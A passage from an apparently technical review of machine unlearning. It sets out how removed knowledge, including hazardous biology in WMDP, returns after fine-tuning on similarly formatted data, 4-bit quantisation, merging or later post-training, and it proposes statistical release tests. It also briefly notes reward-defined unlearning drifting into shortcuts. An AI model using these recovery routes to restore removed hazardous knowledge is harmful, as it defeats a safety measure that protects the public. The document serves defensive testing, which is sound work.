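Ordinary business data could easily create this situation. A company might unlearn the records of former customers and later train the model on the records of new ones. Both sets come from the same database in the same format, but a search of the new records for the removed names would find nothing. The same mechanism may explain why training on TOFU's retain set restored removed answers in experiments by Chen and colleagues, since that set contains similar questions about other authors.

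TOFU is unusually repetitive, however, and models learn it in a short fine-tuning run. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran two tests on knowledge from pre-training, the long initial training on general text. In one, they used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter, then tested the model on ten trivia questions about the series. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the passages at least partly answered five of the questions. Fine-tuning on matching questions about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, sometimes raised the score to or above the original model's.

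A score above the original's suggests that recovery wasn't the only cause of the improvement. This version of Llama-2-7B was not trained as a chatbot, so fine-tuning it on question-and-answer pairs could make it better at answering questions of any kind. The original model was tested without this fine-tuning, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The other test, on WMDP, addresses that objection because the removed biology papers and the test questions differ in form. Yoon and colleagues wrote one fine-tuning set that copied sentences from a removed paper but replaced the key terms with nonsense, and another that copied the form of the test questions. The altered sentences restored almost all of the original performance after about 24 updates, while the question-style set restored much less. Recovery therefore probably depends on similarity to the form of the unlearned text, not the form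 of the test. The result is tentative because there were only five test questions. The altered sentences also still named the enzymes described in the paper, so they shared some of its topic as well as its form.

### Updates, examples and LoRA

The amount of training matters too, and some of the most direct measurements come from image generators. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model, to remove either 100 celebrities or three types of object (cars, ships and birds). They then fine-tuned the model on other celebrities or objects, usually for 1,000 steps with LoRA.

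Each prompt asked for a removed person or object, and the scores below give the share of images in which a classifier recognised it. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Celebrities: unlearned | After fine-tuning | Objects: unlearned | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 19% | 99% |
| SDD | 56% | 97% | 0% | 36% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 0% | 100% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% | 40% | 100% |
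| SalUn | 36% | 94% | 83% | 91% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 5% | 3% |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Several of the "unlearned" scores, most obviously SalUn's on objects, are high enough to show that the method never removed the concept. Iron Man, the character removed in the copyright test, came back less, appearing in 0% to 37% of images after fine-tuning, depending on the method.

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the fine-tuning images as unrelated to the removed concepts, but they are related in form. When the fine-tuning images were of celebrities, both their captions and the test prompts used phrases such as "A portrait of [name]". These are high-risk jobs by the standard of Yoon and colleagues, and it is impossible to separate the effect of topic from the effect of form from these results.

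Suriyakumar and colleagues removed ten celebrities from a model with MACE, then varied the number of images and steps used in later fine-tuning. The celebrities reappeared more often with more images or more steps, but even small jobs brought them back to some extent. The classifier recognised them in 12% of generated images after 20 steps of training on 250 images, and in 16% after 1,000 steps on only 50 images.

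These are short runs by commercial standards. The number of updates in a job is the number of examples multiplied by the number of epochs and divided by the batch size, which is how many examples the model processes per update. A customer who supplies 250 examples and trains for three epochs with a batch size of 16 makes about 47 updates. Yoon and colleagues' longest TOFU runs had the same number of updates, and most of the names came back by the halfway point, so a small dataset doesn't justify skipping a check.

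The evidence on LoRA is mixed and doesn't justify treating it as safer than full fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues unlearned TOFU authors by changing all the weights, and found that later training with LoRA restored the names faster than full fine-tuning did. However, they set the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, 50 times higher for LoRA. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, but with a gap that large it is hard to tell whether the method or the setting caused the difference. Suriyakumar and colleagues found the opposite after unlearning with UCE. The erased content did not return under LoRA, but returned slightly under full fine-tuning. All the scores in that comparison were below 1%, so it is weak evidence about unlearning methods that are easier to reverse.

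The choice of unlearning method made a larger difference. UCE calculates its edit with a formula and changes only the weights that connect the prompt's words to the image. It held up well on celebrities and objects, while the five methods that rely on fine-tuning did not. But UCE left 65% of the images classed as unsafe in a test of violent and other unsafe content. Removing more concepts at once made ESD more fragile but had no clear effect on the other six methods.

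This 2024 work used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with some tests repeated on version 2.1. Its percentages don't carry over to language models or newer image generators, but the general finding that a few dozen updates can matter agrees with the results on TOFU.

### What the theory adds

Topic and form could both be stand-ins for something more basic, namely whether the new data pushes the weights in a direction that also affects the removed knowledge. Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed this in a linear model of diffusion, assuming that unlearning had succeeded completely. They derive a lower bound on the part of the fine-tuning gradient that points towards the removed concept:

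gradient towards the removed concept ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

Here α falls from 1 to 0 as noise replaces the image, and γ is the smallest overlap between any fine-tuning direction and the removed concept. The paper concludes that any overlap brings back some of the concept, but the bound supports less than that. If even one direction has no overlap, γ is zero and the bound does not guarantee that any of the concept returns.

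More recent theory follows language models through a tangent kernel. For two pieces of text, the kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the model's outputs, so it measures how much a training step on one text changes the output for the other. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use it to describe how training changes s, the probability that a model behaves as its developer wants. For unlearning, that means giving an answer that does not express the removed knowledge. In a simplified case, one training step changes s in proportion to

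s(1 − s) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ p(q₊ − q₋)

rebound force = −s Σ q₊² + (1 − s) Σ q₋²

The sums run over all possible next tokens. Here p is the token probabilities in the training data, q₊ is the model's token probabilities in answers without the removed knowledge, and q₋ is its token probabilities in answers that express it. If the training data looks more like the answers that express the knowledge than the answers without it, the driving force is negative and the knowledge tends to return.

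The rebound force depends only on the state of the model. Just after successful unlearning, s is close to 1, so the force is close to −Σ q₊² and also favours a return. It is strongest when the replacement answers are all alike. Σ q₊² is 1 if the model always gives the same token, and 0.1 if it spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens. This suggests that a model trained to give one stock refusal would be especially fragile. Huang and colleagues did not test that on unlearned models, but a result from Yoon and colleagues is consistent with it. Models that had learned to refuse or answer "I don't know" about the TOFU authors recovered nearly all the names within a few steps, faster than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

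The kernel alone doesn't show whether topic or form matters more, because someone still has to measure which data has the stronger connection. Huang and colleagues suggest that text on a related topic could have a strong one. Yoon and colleagues measured a similar quantity on their unlearned TOFU models, the cosine similarity between the average gradients of two datasets. They found that the same-form questions were much closer to the test questions than the same-topic ones were. A developer with access to the weights and the forget set could make this comparison before training, although nobody in these studies tested it for screening real jobs.

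Huang and colleagues call their theory a "candidate" account of benign relearning, and their experiments cover safety training, misaligned behaviour and the sentiment of film reviews. The theory excludes RMU, which works on internal representations. It also covers only knowledge that fine-tuning installed, because it assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable, an assumption that fails during pre-training. It can therefore apply to TOFU's invented authors but not to the hazardous knowledge in WMDP or to a book in the pre-training data. For both reasons, the theory does not cover the reversal of RMU on Zephyr.

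### What screening a dataset can rule out

Searching a planned dataset can show whether it contains known names, passages or answers from the forget set. Exact matching misses paraphrases, though, and the birthday in BLUR shows how easily an answer can end up in data meant to exclude it. For hazardous knowledge, even a perfect comparison with the forget set would leave much of the subject unchecked.

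Checking fine-tuning data for similar form catches risks that a topic filter would miss. The comparison should include the text of the forget set as well as the test questions. Edit distance is a crude measure because a long name can lower the similarity score of two otherwise identical sentences, but the choice of measure may not matter much. Yoon and colleagues also selected fine-tuning questions by grammatical pattern and by sentence structure, and training on each selection restored between 60% and 80% of the names. They compared sets with similarity scores of 0.45 and 0.23, so their work doesn't establish where between those values the risk begins to rise.

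Yoon and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning service can reject data about a removed person, but a filter strict enough to reject everything in a common question format would also turn away legitimate customers.

A job that scores low on both topic and form can still undo unlearning. School mathematics problems share neither the subject nor the style of biology papers, yet training on them undid most of the removal RMU had achieved in Zephyr. A developer also couldn't have predicted from topic that the pronoun puzzles were far riskier for the news model than the film reviews. Developers can use screening to decide which jobs to test first and most thoroughly, but not to skip testing any of them.

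## Testing a model before and after its weights change

Since screening a dataset can't clear a fine-tuning job, a developer has to measure what happens to the removed knowledge when the weights change. The existing studies supply the parts of a three-step test:

1. List the changes that trigger a new test: fine-tuning, merging with another model, quantisation (storing each weight in fewer bits) and pruning (setting some weights to zero to shrink the model). Experiments on unlearned models support including fine-tuning and quantisation. Merging and pruning are on the list by inference from how they alter the weights.
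2. Before deployment, fine-tune copies of the unlearned model on several unrelated datasets and test each copy at every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues used several datasets in their experiments, and Yoon and colleagues took readings throughout training because recovery can peak before the end. Combining the two as a release test is an inference from their results.
3. Repeat the removal test on the exact model that will ship, after any merging and compression. This step is an inference from the evidence on quantisation.

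### Quantisation, pruning and merging

Quantisation can reverse unlearning without further training. Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits, and quantisation reduces this to 8 or 4 bits so that the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. An 8-bit version allows only 256 different values within a group of weights, and a 4-bit version allows only 16.

The finding comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They used gradient ascent and NPO to unlearn the MUSE news articles and Harry Potter books, then rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. To protect the model's other abilities during unlearning, they added either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set ("matching" in the table). Each cell gives the score before and after rounding,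 and lower scores mean better removal.

| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent, matching | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 |
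| NPO, retain training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 |
| NPO, matching | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 |

After rounding to 4 bits, three of the four unlearned news models reproduced the articles about as well as the quantised original did. On average, models unlearned with these four methods kept 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after. The retrained reference model changed little, so rounding doesn't create such knowledge in a model that never had it. Rounding to 8 bits changed no unlearned model's VerbMem score by more than 1.2 points. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit techniques that use sample text to reduce rounding error, gave much the same results on the news articles as plain rounding.

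The size of the effect is less certain for facts than for wording. Elsewhere in the same paper, the books model unlearned with NPO and retain training scores 3.2 on VerbMem and 27.4 on KnowMem before rounding, instead of 0.4 and 13.4. Rounding still restores most of the wording in that case, but it raises KnowMem by only 4.5 points instead of 18.5.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by the distance between the values that a quantised weight can take:

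step = largest weight in the group / 2^(bits − 1)

If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 7.8, so most of the change remains. Unlearning tends to make small changes because developers choose low learning rates to protect the rest of the model. The MUSE benchmark uses a peak rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama-3-8B.

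*QUAIL* (2026) makes the same argument in terms of probability, stating that a change smaller than half a step will often vanish. Some small changes survive because they cross a rounding boundary. If a weight moves from 12 to 13, for example, its rounded value jumps from 0 to 25. Rounding therefore discards most small changes and exaggerates a few, which makes reversal likely but not certain.

Later studies found the same effect for standard methods, but not in every case. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found the worst losses at 4 bits, while 8-bit models were generally close to full precision. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven methods on TOFU and found that the one with the best removal score at full precision was the most fragile after 4-bit rounding. That experiment used a single random seed and simulated the rounding on LoRA adapter weights. According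 to the paper, a model with the adapter merged into it behaves differently.

The main evidence against a general rule comes from *OpenUnlearning*, in which Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) quantised roughly 400 small models unlearned on TOFU by eight methods. They rated each measure of removal from 0 to 1, where 1 means that its scores did not rise after 4-bit quantisation. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, got 0.93, so the models' written answers mostly stayed the same. The probability of the correct answer got only 0.60, and membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data, got between 0.48 and 0.61. Quantisation may therefore make removed knowledge easier to detect in a model's probabilities without changing what the model writes.

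Some newer unlearning methods hold up better under quantization, according to the papers that propose them. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits on MUSE or WMDP. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), three of four MUSE scores rose by less than 5 points or fell, but KnowMem on the news articles rose by 9.4, compared with 2.8 for the retrained reference. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports less recovery with its own method. Its 4-bit scores for the older methods match those of Zhang, Wang and colleagues to the decimal, so they were probably copied, not independently replicated.

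Developers have to test a 4-bit release because they can't assume it is either safe or compromised. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for models that handle images and text, treats each quantisation technique as a separate case and records the technique's settings and any sample text used. A pass for one 4-bit file shouldn't count as a pass for another that was made differently.

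An unlearned model is worth retesting after pruning because the usual kind of pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, which also erases any changes unlearning made to them. If most of the unlearning update is in small weights, pruning could undo much of it.

Merging models can dilute an unlearning update. Suppose W is the original weights, U is the unlearning update, and V is the change another team made by fine-tuning a copy of the original. Averaging the two models gives W + U/2 + V/2, so only half of the unlearning update is left. The merged model might still seem to work normally. When Siddiqui and colleagues mixed a classifier's original weights with the weights produced by SCRUB unlearning, performance never collapsed at any proportion.

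A tester who receives a modified checkpoint without the data used to modify it can use the method in *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which compares the internal activations of two checkpoints on general text and labels the features that grew or shrank. A stronger cluster of virology features would be a reason to run the removal test. It couldn't replace that test, because the paper evaluates the method on the side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning, not on the return of removed knowledge.

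### Choosing a control

Before deployment, testers should fine-tune the model on several different datasets, at least one of which uses the same sentence form as the forget set. They should then compare the score after fine-tuning with a control, chosen according to the question they want to answer.

| Control | What the comparison shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model before fine-tuning | How far the score moved | Why it moved |
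| Original model after the same fine-tuning | How much of the removal is left, and whether the new data changes the score of a model that has the knowledge | Whether a model without the knowledge would have gained it |
| Retrained reference after the same fine-tuning | How much a model could learn or infer without ever having seen the forget set | Nothing about cause, but it requires training from scratch |

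The retrained reference's score barely moves on TOFU, which can make the reference seem unnecessary. The score does move for the knowledge graph embedding models that Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) studied in *When Forgotten Facts Return*. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). An embedding model represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers, and uses these lists to rank possible answers when part of a triple is missing. Search and recommendation systems use such models, and their operators keep training them as new facts arrive.

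Facts in a graph help to predict one another. A model that has never seen someone's nationality may infer it from their birthplace and employer, and further training can improve the inference. Fazel and colleagues found that retrained references did regain some of the deleted facts when they trained on new data that contained none of them. Their measure, leakage, therefore subtracts what the reference gains:

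leakage = (U_after − U_before) − (R_after − R_before)

U and R are the scores of the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the deleted facts. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a fact 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, and so on. In a made-up example, the unlearned model rises from 0.10 to 0.20 after fine-tuning, and the reference rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The leakage is 0.04. More than half of the apparent reversal would have happened anyway, since the reference rose by 0.06.

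Fazel and colleagues used two existing methods and one of their own, KAU, to delete a tenth of the training facts from two public graphs. They then gave every model the same further training. These results are for one type of embedding, TransE, and use the training settings that made each method leak most. Each percentage is the leakage divided by the gap between the original model and the reference before the update.

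| Method | FB15k-237: leakage | Share of gap | CoDEx-L: leakage | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 0.044 | 76.1% | 0.052 | 31.3% |
| ZeroFisher | 0.074 | 129.0% | 0.108 | 64.5% |
| KAU | 0.022 | 37.5% | 0.021 | 12.8% |

A share can exceed 100% because a heavily edited model may start below the reference. At release, GraphDPO ranked the deleted facts in FB15k-237 nearly as low as the reference did, so a test then would have shown little wrong.

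These embedding models are far simpler than language models, so the percentages don't carry over, though the reason for the control probably does. TOFU's invented authors are largely unrelated, whereas facts in virology or chemistry support each other much as facts in a graph do. Hazardous knowledge is therefore where inferring a removed fact from related ones is most likely to look like a reversal of unlearning, and also where retraining is least affordable.

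One substitute is a set of matched control questions. Chen, He and colleagues count a rise in scores after quantisation as recovery of the target only if scores on similar questions about other material don't rise by a comparable amount. Extending their rule to fine-tuning is an inference, but the same logic applies. If scores on hazardous biology and unrelated geology both rise by 5 points, the model may simply have become better at answering questions.

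Matched questions can't show whether a model inferred the removed facts from related ones it kept. They can also hide a real reversal if unlearning damaged the control knowledge too. In the MUSE news model, fine-tuning on pronoun puzzles restored facts the model was meant to keep along with deleted wording, so subtracting the rise in kept facts from the rise in deleted wording would have made the reversal look smaller than it was. The tester should therefore choose control questions that the unlearned model still answers as well as the original model did.

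Planted facts are another possible substitute. The developer first teaches the model some invented facts, keeps a copy that never saw them, and then unlearns them together with the real target. As in TOFU, the copy serves as a retrained reference and requires only a short fine-tuning run. But recently planted facts may return more or less easily than knowledge from pre-training, so a good result for them is only indirect evidence about the real target.

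### Separating reversal from noise

Suppose a test has 500 four-option questions and a model scores 32% after unlearning. If the questions are a random sample of the subject, the standard error of that score is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the new score has a similar error. Treating the two as independent gives

standard error of the difference ≈ √(2.1² + 2.1²) ≈ 3 points

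A difference is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds about twice its standard error, here 6 points. A rise to 40% exceeds that threshold, but a rise to 36% could be sampling error.

This calculation wastes information, because both models answer the same questions. A paired comparison counts only the questions on which they differ. Let b be the number that changed from wrong to right and c the number that changed from right to wrong:

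rise = (b − c) / n

standard error of the rise = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

A rise from 32% to 36% is a net gain of 20 correct answers, from 160 to 180. The strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in either direction.

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Rise | Standard error | Rise / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 102 | 4 points | 3.0 points | 1.3 |
| 30 | 10 | 4 points | 1.3 points | 3.2 |

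If the two models' answers were unrelated, about 122 would improve and 102 would get worse, and comparing them question by question would not help. If only 40 answers changed and 30 of them improved, the same rise to 36% would be clear evidence that some unlearned knowledge had returned. Testers should therefore save the answer to every question as well as the total.

A result within sampling error doesn't show that the removed knowledge is still gone. In the unpaired comparison, a measured rise of 4 points is compatible with a true rise of almost 10. It is better to set the largest acceptable rise before testing and pass the model only if the upper end of the 95% interval (the measured rise plus about two standard errors) is below that limit.

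If the limit is 5 points and the original model scored 64%, fine-tuning can undo roughly a sixth of the removal. A paired result in which 20 answers improved and 20 got worse has an upper end of about 2.5 points and passes. The rise to 36% with 40 changed answers has an upper end of about 6.5 points and fails. In an unpaired comparison of 500 questions, even a model whose score had not changed would fail, because the upper end would be nearly 6 points. The developer would then need paired answers or more questions, and should check for this problem before looking at any results.

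The limit is a judgement about harm and can't be derived from statistics. Setting it beforehand matters because a team with a finished product has a strong incentive to decide that 6 points is tolerable.

Testing at every checkpoint adds another source of error. With six datasets and ten checkpoints each, a tester takes 60 readings. If each has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the tester should expect one or two even when no deleted knowledge has returned, and the highest reading will usually overstate the true rise. To avoid this, Fazel and colleagues split 1,000 deleted facts in half. They used one half to choose the worst of 48 training settings for each method and reported scores on the other half. With 500 questions, the same split leaves 250 for the final score and raises the unpaired standard error from 3 points to about 4.2.

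Doshi and Stickland found large differences between checkpoints made with identical settings, so a developer should repeat at least the riskiest training run with a different random seed.

### Training on the removed material

Testing a model after ordinary fine-tuning shows what knowledge might return by accident. Researchers also train the model directly on the removed subject to find out how much knowledge of it remains in the weights.

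Chen, He and colleagues split material related to the target into two halves, then train the unlearned model on one and test it on questions from the other. They train a retained-data reference model on the same number of examples for the same number of steps, and check whether the unlearned model recovers the target knowledge faster. A model should not be able to infer the test answers from the training half. If the training half gives a person's employer and the test asks which city they work in, a model can work out the answer without having remembered it.

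Another option is to train the models on the forget set itself. Every model will then learn the material, so the test should measure how fast each one does. Dorna and colleagues divide the reference model's increase in score by the unlearned model's increase, capping the result at 1. If the reference goes from 0.1 to 0.3 while the unlearned model goes from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.5, and the unlearned model has relearned twice as much from the same training. They used the ratio mainly to judge whether measures of removal are reliable. For ROUGE it was 0.48, because many models that seemed to have forgotten the material relearned it faster than the reference did.

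Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn speed into a single number for image classifiers and image generators. They train the unlearned model on the forget set, measure its error there after each step, subtract the error of a model fully trained on that set, and add up the differences. Suppose the fully trained model's error is 0.1, and two unlearned models both start at 0.9:

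| Model | Error at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Relearning convergence delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.3 |
| B | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.9 |

Suppose two models, A and B, score the same on an ordinary removal test, but B relearns the removed material faster. B probably kept more of it. Earlier researchers timed relearning in seconds, which depends on the hardware.

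The measure has weaknesses as a release test. It includes the error at step 0, so a model can score well by performing very badly at the start. A model too damaged to learn anything would also score well. The definition includes no comparison with a retrained model, so the score alone doesn't show how long a delay would count as successful removal. Tran and Woo also prove an upper bound on the delay for convex losses, which are simpler than those of neural networks, but raising that bound only makes a long delay possible and doesn't guarantee one.

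A model that stays unlearned after fine-tuning on ordinary data may still fail when fine-tuned on the removed material. Wang and colleagues' NPO version of Zephyr stayed mostly unlearned through fine-tuning on six ordinary tasks, but training on 60 passages from the forget set reversed the unlearning.

Testing a model only by fine-tuning it on the removed material can also miss failures, even though this looks like a harsher test than fine-tuning on other data. In Yoon and colleagues' TOFU runs, a developer who fine-tuned only on questions about the forgotten authors would have approved a model even though fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about other authors could reverse its unlearning.

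### False reassurance and cost

Multiple-choice tests can be scored automatically, but they can make removal look better than it is. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 32% on four-option questions means it knows about 9% of the answers, because (0.32 − 0.25) / 0.75 is roughly 0.09. On a 500-question test that is about 47 answers, and the total score doesn't show whether they are harmless.

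A low score may also reflect the wording of the questions. Dorna and colleagues cite a result from Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrasing raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. A test set should therefore contain several versions of each question. Versions of the same question don't count as independent questions in the standard error calculation.

Chen, He and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images and text, to test how well different measures separate models that had learned the target facts from models that hadn't. They calculated the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen informed model above an uninformed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Classification accuracy, for which the model picks an answer instead of writing one, reached only 0.604. BLEU, which compares the wording of a written answer with the correct one, reached 0.910.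 These figures come from one image-and-text benchmark and may not hold for WMDP, but they are a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone.

In their comparison of text models, Dorna and colleagues found that the most reliable measure overall was extraction strength, which is how little of a correct answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest. This measure could catch cases like the TOFU models that had lost the stock opening of an answer but retained the name that followed.

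Every removal test needs a test of general usefulness alongside it. When Chen, He and colleagues compared ten methods, gradient ascent had the highest robustness score, 0.881, above even the 0.776 of a model trained only on retained data. But its usefulness score was 0.066, compared with 0.444 for the model trained only on retained data. Gradient ascent had largely broken the model, so an attack had little left to recover.

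The computing time that testing needs depends mostly on the choice of control. Fine-tuning the unlearned model and the original model separately on each of six datasets takes 12 runs. At the speed Doshi and Stickland reported, about 20 minutes for 1,000 steps on one GPU, 12 runs of that length would take around four hours for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Testing ten checkpoints per run on 500 multiple-choice questions adds 60,000 answers, each of which needs only one pass through the model. Written answers take longer because the model generates them token by token, so a developer could use multiple choice at every checkpoint and save the written tests for the worst few checkpoints and the model that ships.

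Retraining a reference model costs far more. For a large commercial model, matched questions and planted facts may be the only affordable substitutes. A developer who tries a new unlearning method can reuse the control results from the original model as long as the datasets and training settings stay the same.

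## The developer's own later training stages

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that unlearning is rarely the last optimisation step in industrial pipelines, but they named no company or pipeline. Their claim is plausible because developers usually follow pre-training with several stages of post-training, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The claim doesn't establish how often commercial developers use unlearning, or at which stage. The developer controls the order of these stages, unlike a customer or an outside user of the weights.

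### Where to put unlearning in the sequence

Unlearning the base model before any post-training takes the least work, because every product built on that base starts from the same unlearned weights. Later training can also repair some of the damage that unlearning does to general ability. However, the training that repairs this damage may also reverse the unlearning, as it did in the MUSE news model. Unlearning first also leaves the most opportunities for removed knowledge to return, since all the post-training comes afterward.

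The developer can also undo unlearning by generating post-training data with another model. If that model never went through unlearning, its answers may contain the removed facts, and the model trained on them will learn those facts again.

A developer that unlearns first has the advantage of knowing roughly what the later data will look like. Wang and colleagues' invariant unlearning method adds a penalty to the unlearning loss that is low when training on a sample dataset would change the model little. They designed the method for fine-tuning that nobody can foresee, and a single unrelated dataset was enough to make the removal more durable. A developer could compute the same penalty on its own instruction data, although that goes beyond what their experiments support.

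If the developer unlearns last, post-training cannot undo the unlearning, and the developer can test the weights it will ship, unless it compresses them afterward. But unlearning can then damage the behaviour that post-training has just produced. A retain loss protects only what the retain set covers, and Wikipedia text contains few examples of following an instruction or refusing a dangerous request. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through post-training when it lost some general knowledge under NPO. A developer who unlearns last should therefore include conversations like those used in post-training in the retain set, and repeat its usual safety and quality tests afterward. When the developer next updates the model, the new training could still undo the unlearning.

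The remaining option is to repeat unlearning after every training stage. This limits how long a reversal can go unnoticed, but four stages then require four unlearning runs, each of which may do new damage to the model. Running the removal test after every stage and unlearning again only when the model fails takes less compute, as does re-applying a stored unlearning update.

Unlearning after the last planned stage is probably the best default, because no later planned training can then undo the removal. This judgement comes from reasoning about how training works, since direct comparisons of the three orders seem scarce.

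### Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

The experiments that showed unlearning can be reversed in language models used supervised fine-tuning or continued training on plain text. Wang and colleagues also started with chat models that had already had instruction and preference training, so their results concern further training of a finished model rather than the first post-training of an unlearned base model.

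Instruction tuning is the later stage most similar to what researchers have tested, because it is supervised fine-tuning on requests and answers. But the tested datasets mostly covered one narrow task each, while an instruction dataset covers many. This variety makes it more likely that some examples share the sentence form of the forget set. In the TOFU experiments by Yoon and colleagues, sharing that form was enough to bring back names. Developers therefore have reason to test this stage carefully, but they can't estimate from these results how much forgotten information would return.

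Preference training instead uses two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, often with a penalty for moving far from a reference model. The penalty may help preserve the removal if the reference is the unlearned model, but if the team is still using a checkpoint from before unlearning, it pulls the weights back towards a model that has the knowledge. A developer can catch this mistake without running an experiment by checking which model is set as the reference.

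In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. Training can't reinforce a removed fact that the model never writes, but if the model writes it occasionally and the reward favours correct answers, it could start to do so more often. The effect may therefore depend on how rare the removed answers had become, and percentages from supervised fine-tuning can't replace measuring it directly.

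Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to make models unlearn. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) tests this on Qwen2.5, using LoRA adapters and the RWKU benchmark of famous people. Some reward definitions improved certain behaviours but moved the model towards new shortcuts, so a developer who unlearns this way should read the model's answers before accepting a good score. This is a separate question from whether reinforcement learning reverses an earlier removal.

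A developer could test its own pipeline with a small pilot. It would apply unlearning to a small base model, run a shortened version of each post-training stage, and repeat the removal test after each one. The original model would go through the same stages as a control. A second run with unlearning at the end would show how much trained behaviour is lost in that order. The results might not hold for a larger model, since the effect of model size was inconsistent on TOFU, but they would at least identify the stage that needs the closest attention.

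### When the later training is another deletion

A developer that accepts deletion requests will run unlearning many times, and each run changes weights that earlier runs edited. The retain loss in each run also trains the model on retained data in the ordinary way, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that such training restored forgotten pictures in the classifiers they studied.

In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) measured what happens to earlier deletions over repeated rounds of unlearning. In one experiment, they started with a ResNet-50 network that had learned to recognise 100 people from the VGGFace2 photo collection. Each unlearning method then removed three people in each of three rounds. The table gives accuracy on test photographs, averaged over three runs, each with different people removed. The reference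 model, retrained without the removed people, scores 0% on them because it never learned to attach their labels to a face.

| Method | First three people, after round 1 | Same people, after round 2 | People kept, after round 1 | People kept, after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| SCRUB | 2.3% | 2.4% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| SalUn | 0.7% | 37.8% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
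| SSD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% |
| Boundary shrinking | 14.3% | 27.4% | 85.2% | 40.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 36.3% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuning on kept people | 7.8% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 85.0% |
| SAFER | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

SalUn gives the removed examples random labels and updates only the weights that matter most to them. It would have passed a test after the first round of deletions, but the second round brought recognition of the first three people back to 37.8%. By the third round of SSD, the network recognised almost nobody, so SSD's zeros are not a sign of successful removal. SCRUB held up well under further deletions, but its removal reversed almost completely when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on retained pictures. Surviving further deletions is therefore weak evidence that a removal will survive other training.

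SAFER is the method that Park and colleagues propose. It keeps the network's representations of each retained class close together, and it trains the network to give removed examples a negative unlearning margin:

unlearning margin = score of the original class − highest score of any other class

If a removed person's own label scores 2.0 and another label scores 3.5, the margin is −1.5 and the network predicts the wrong name. The method worked on VGGFace2 and worked nearly as well on CIFAR-100, where the highest accuracy on any removed class was 0.1%.

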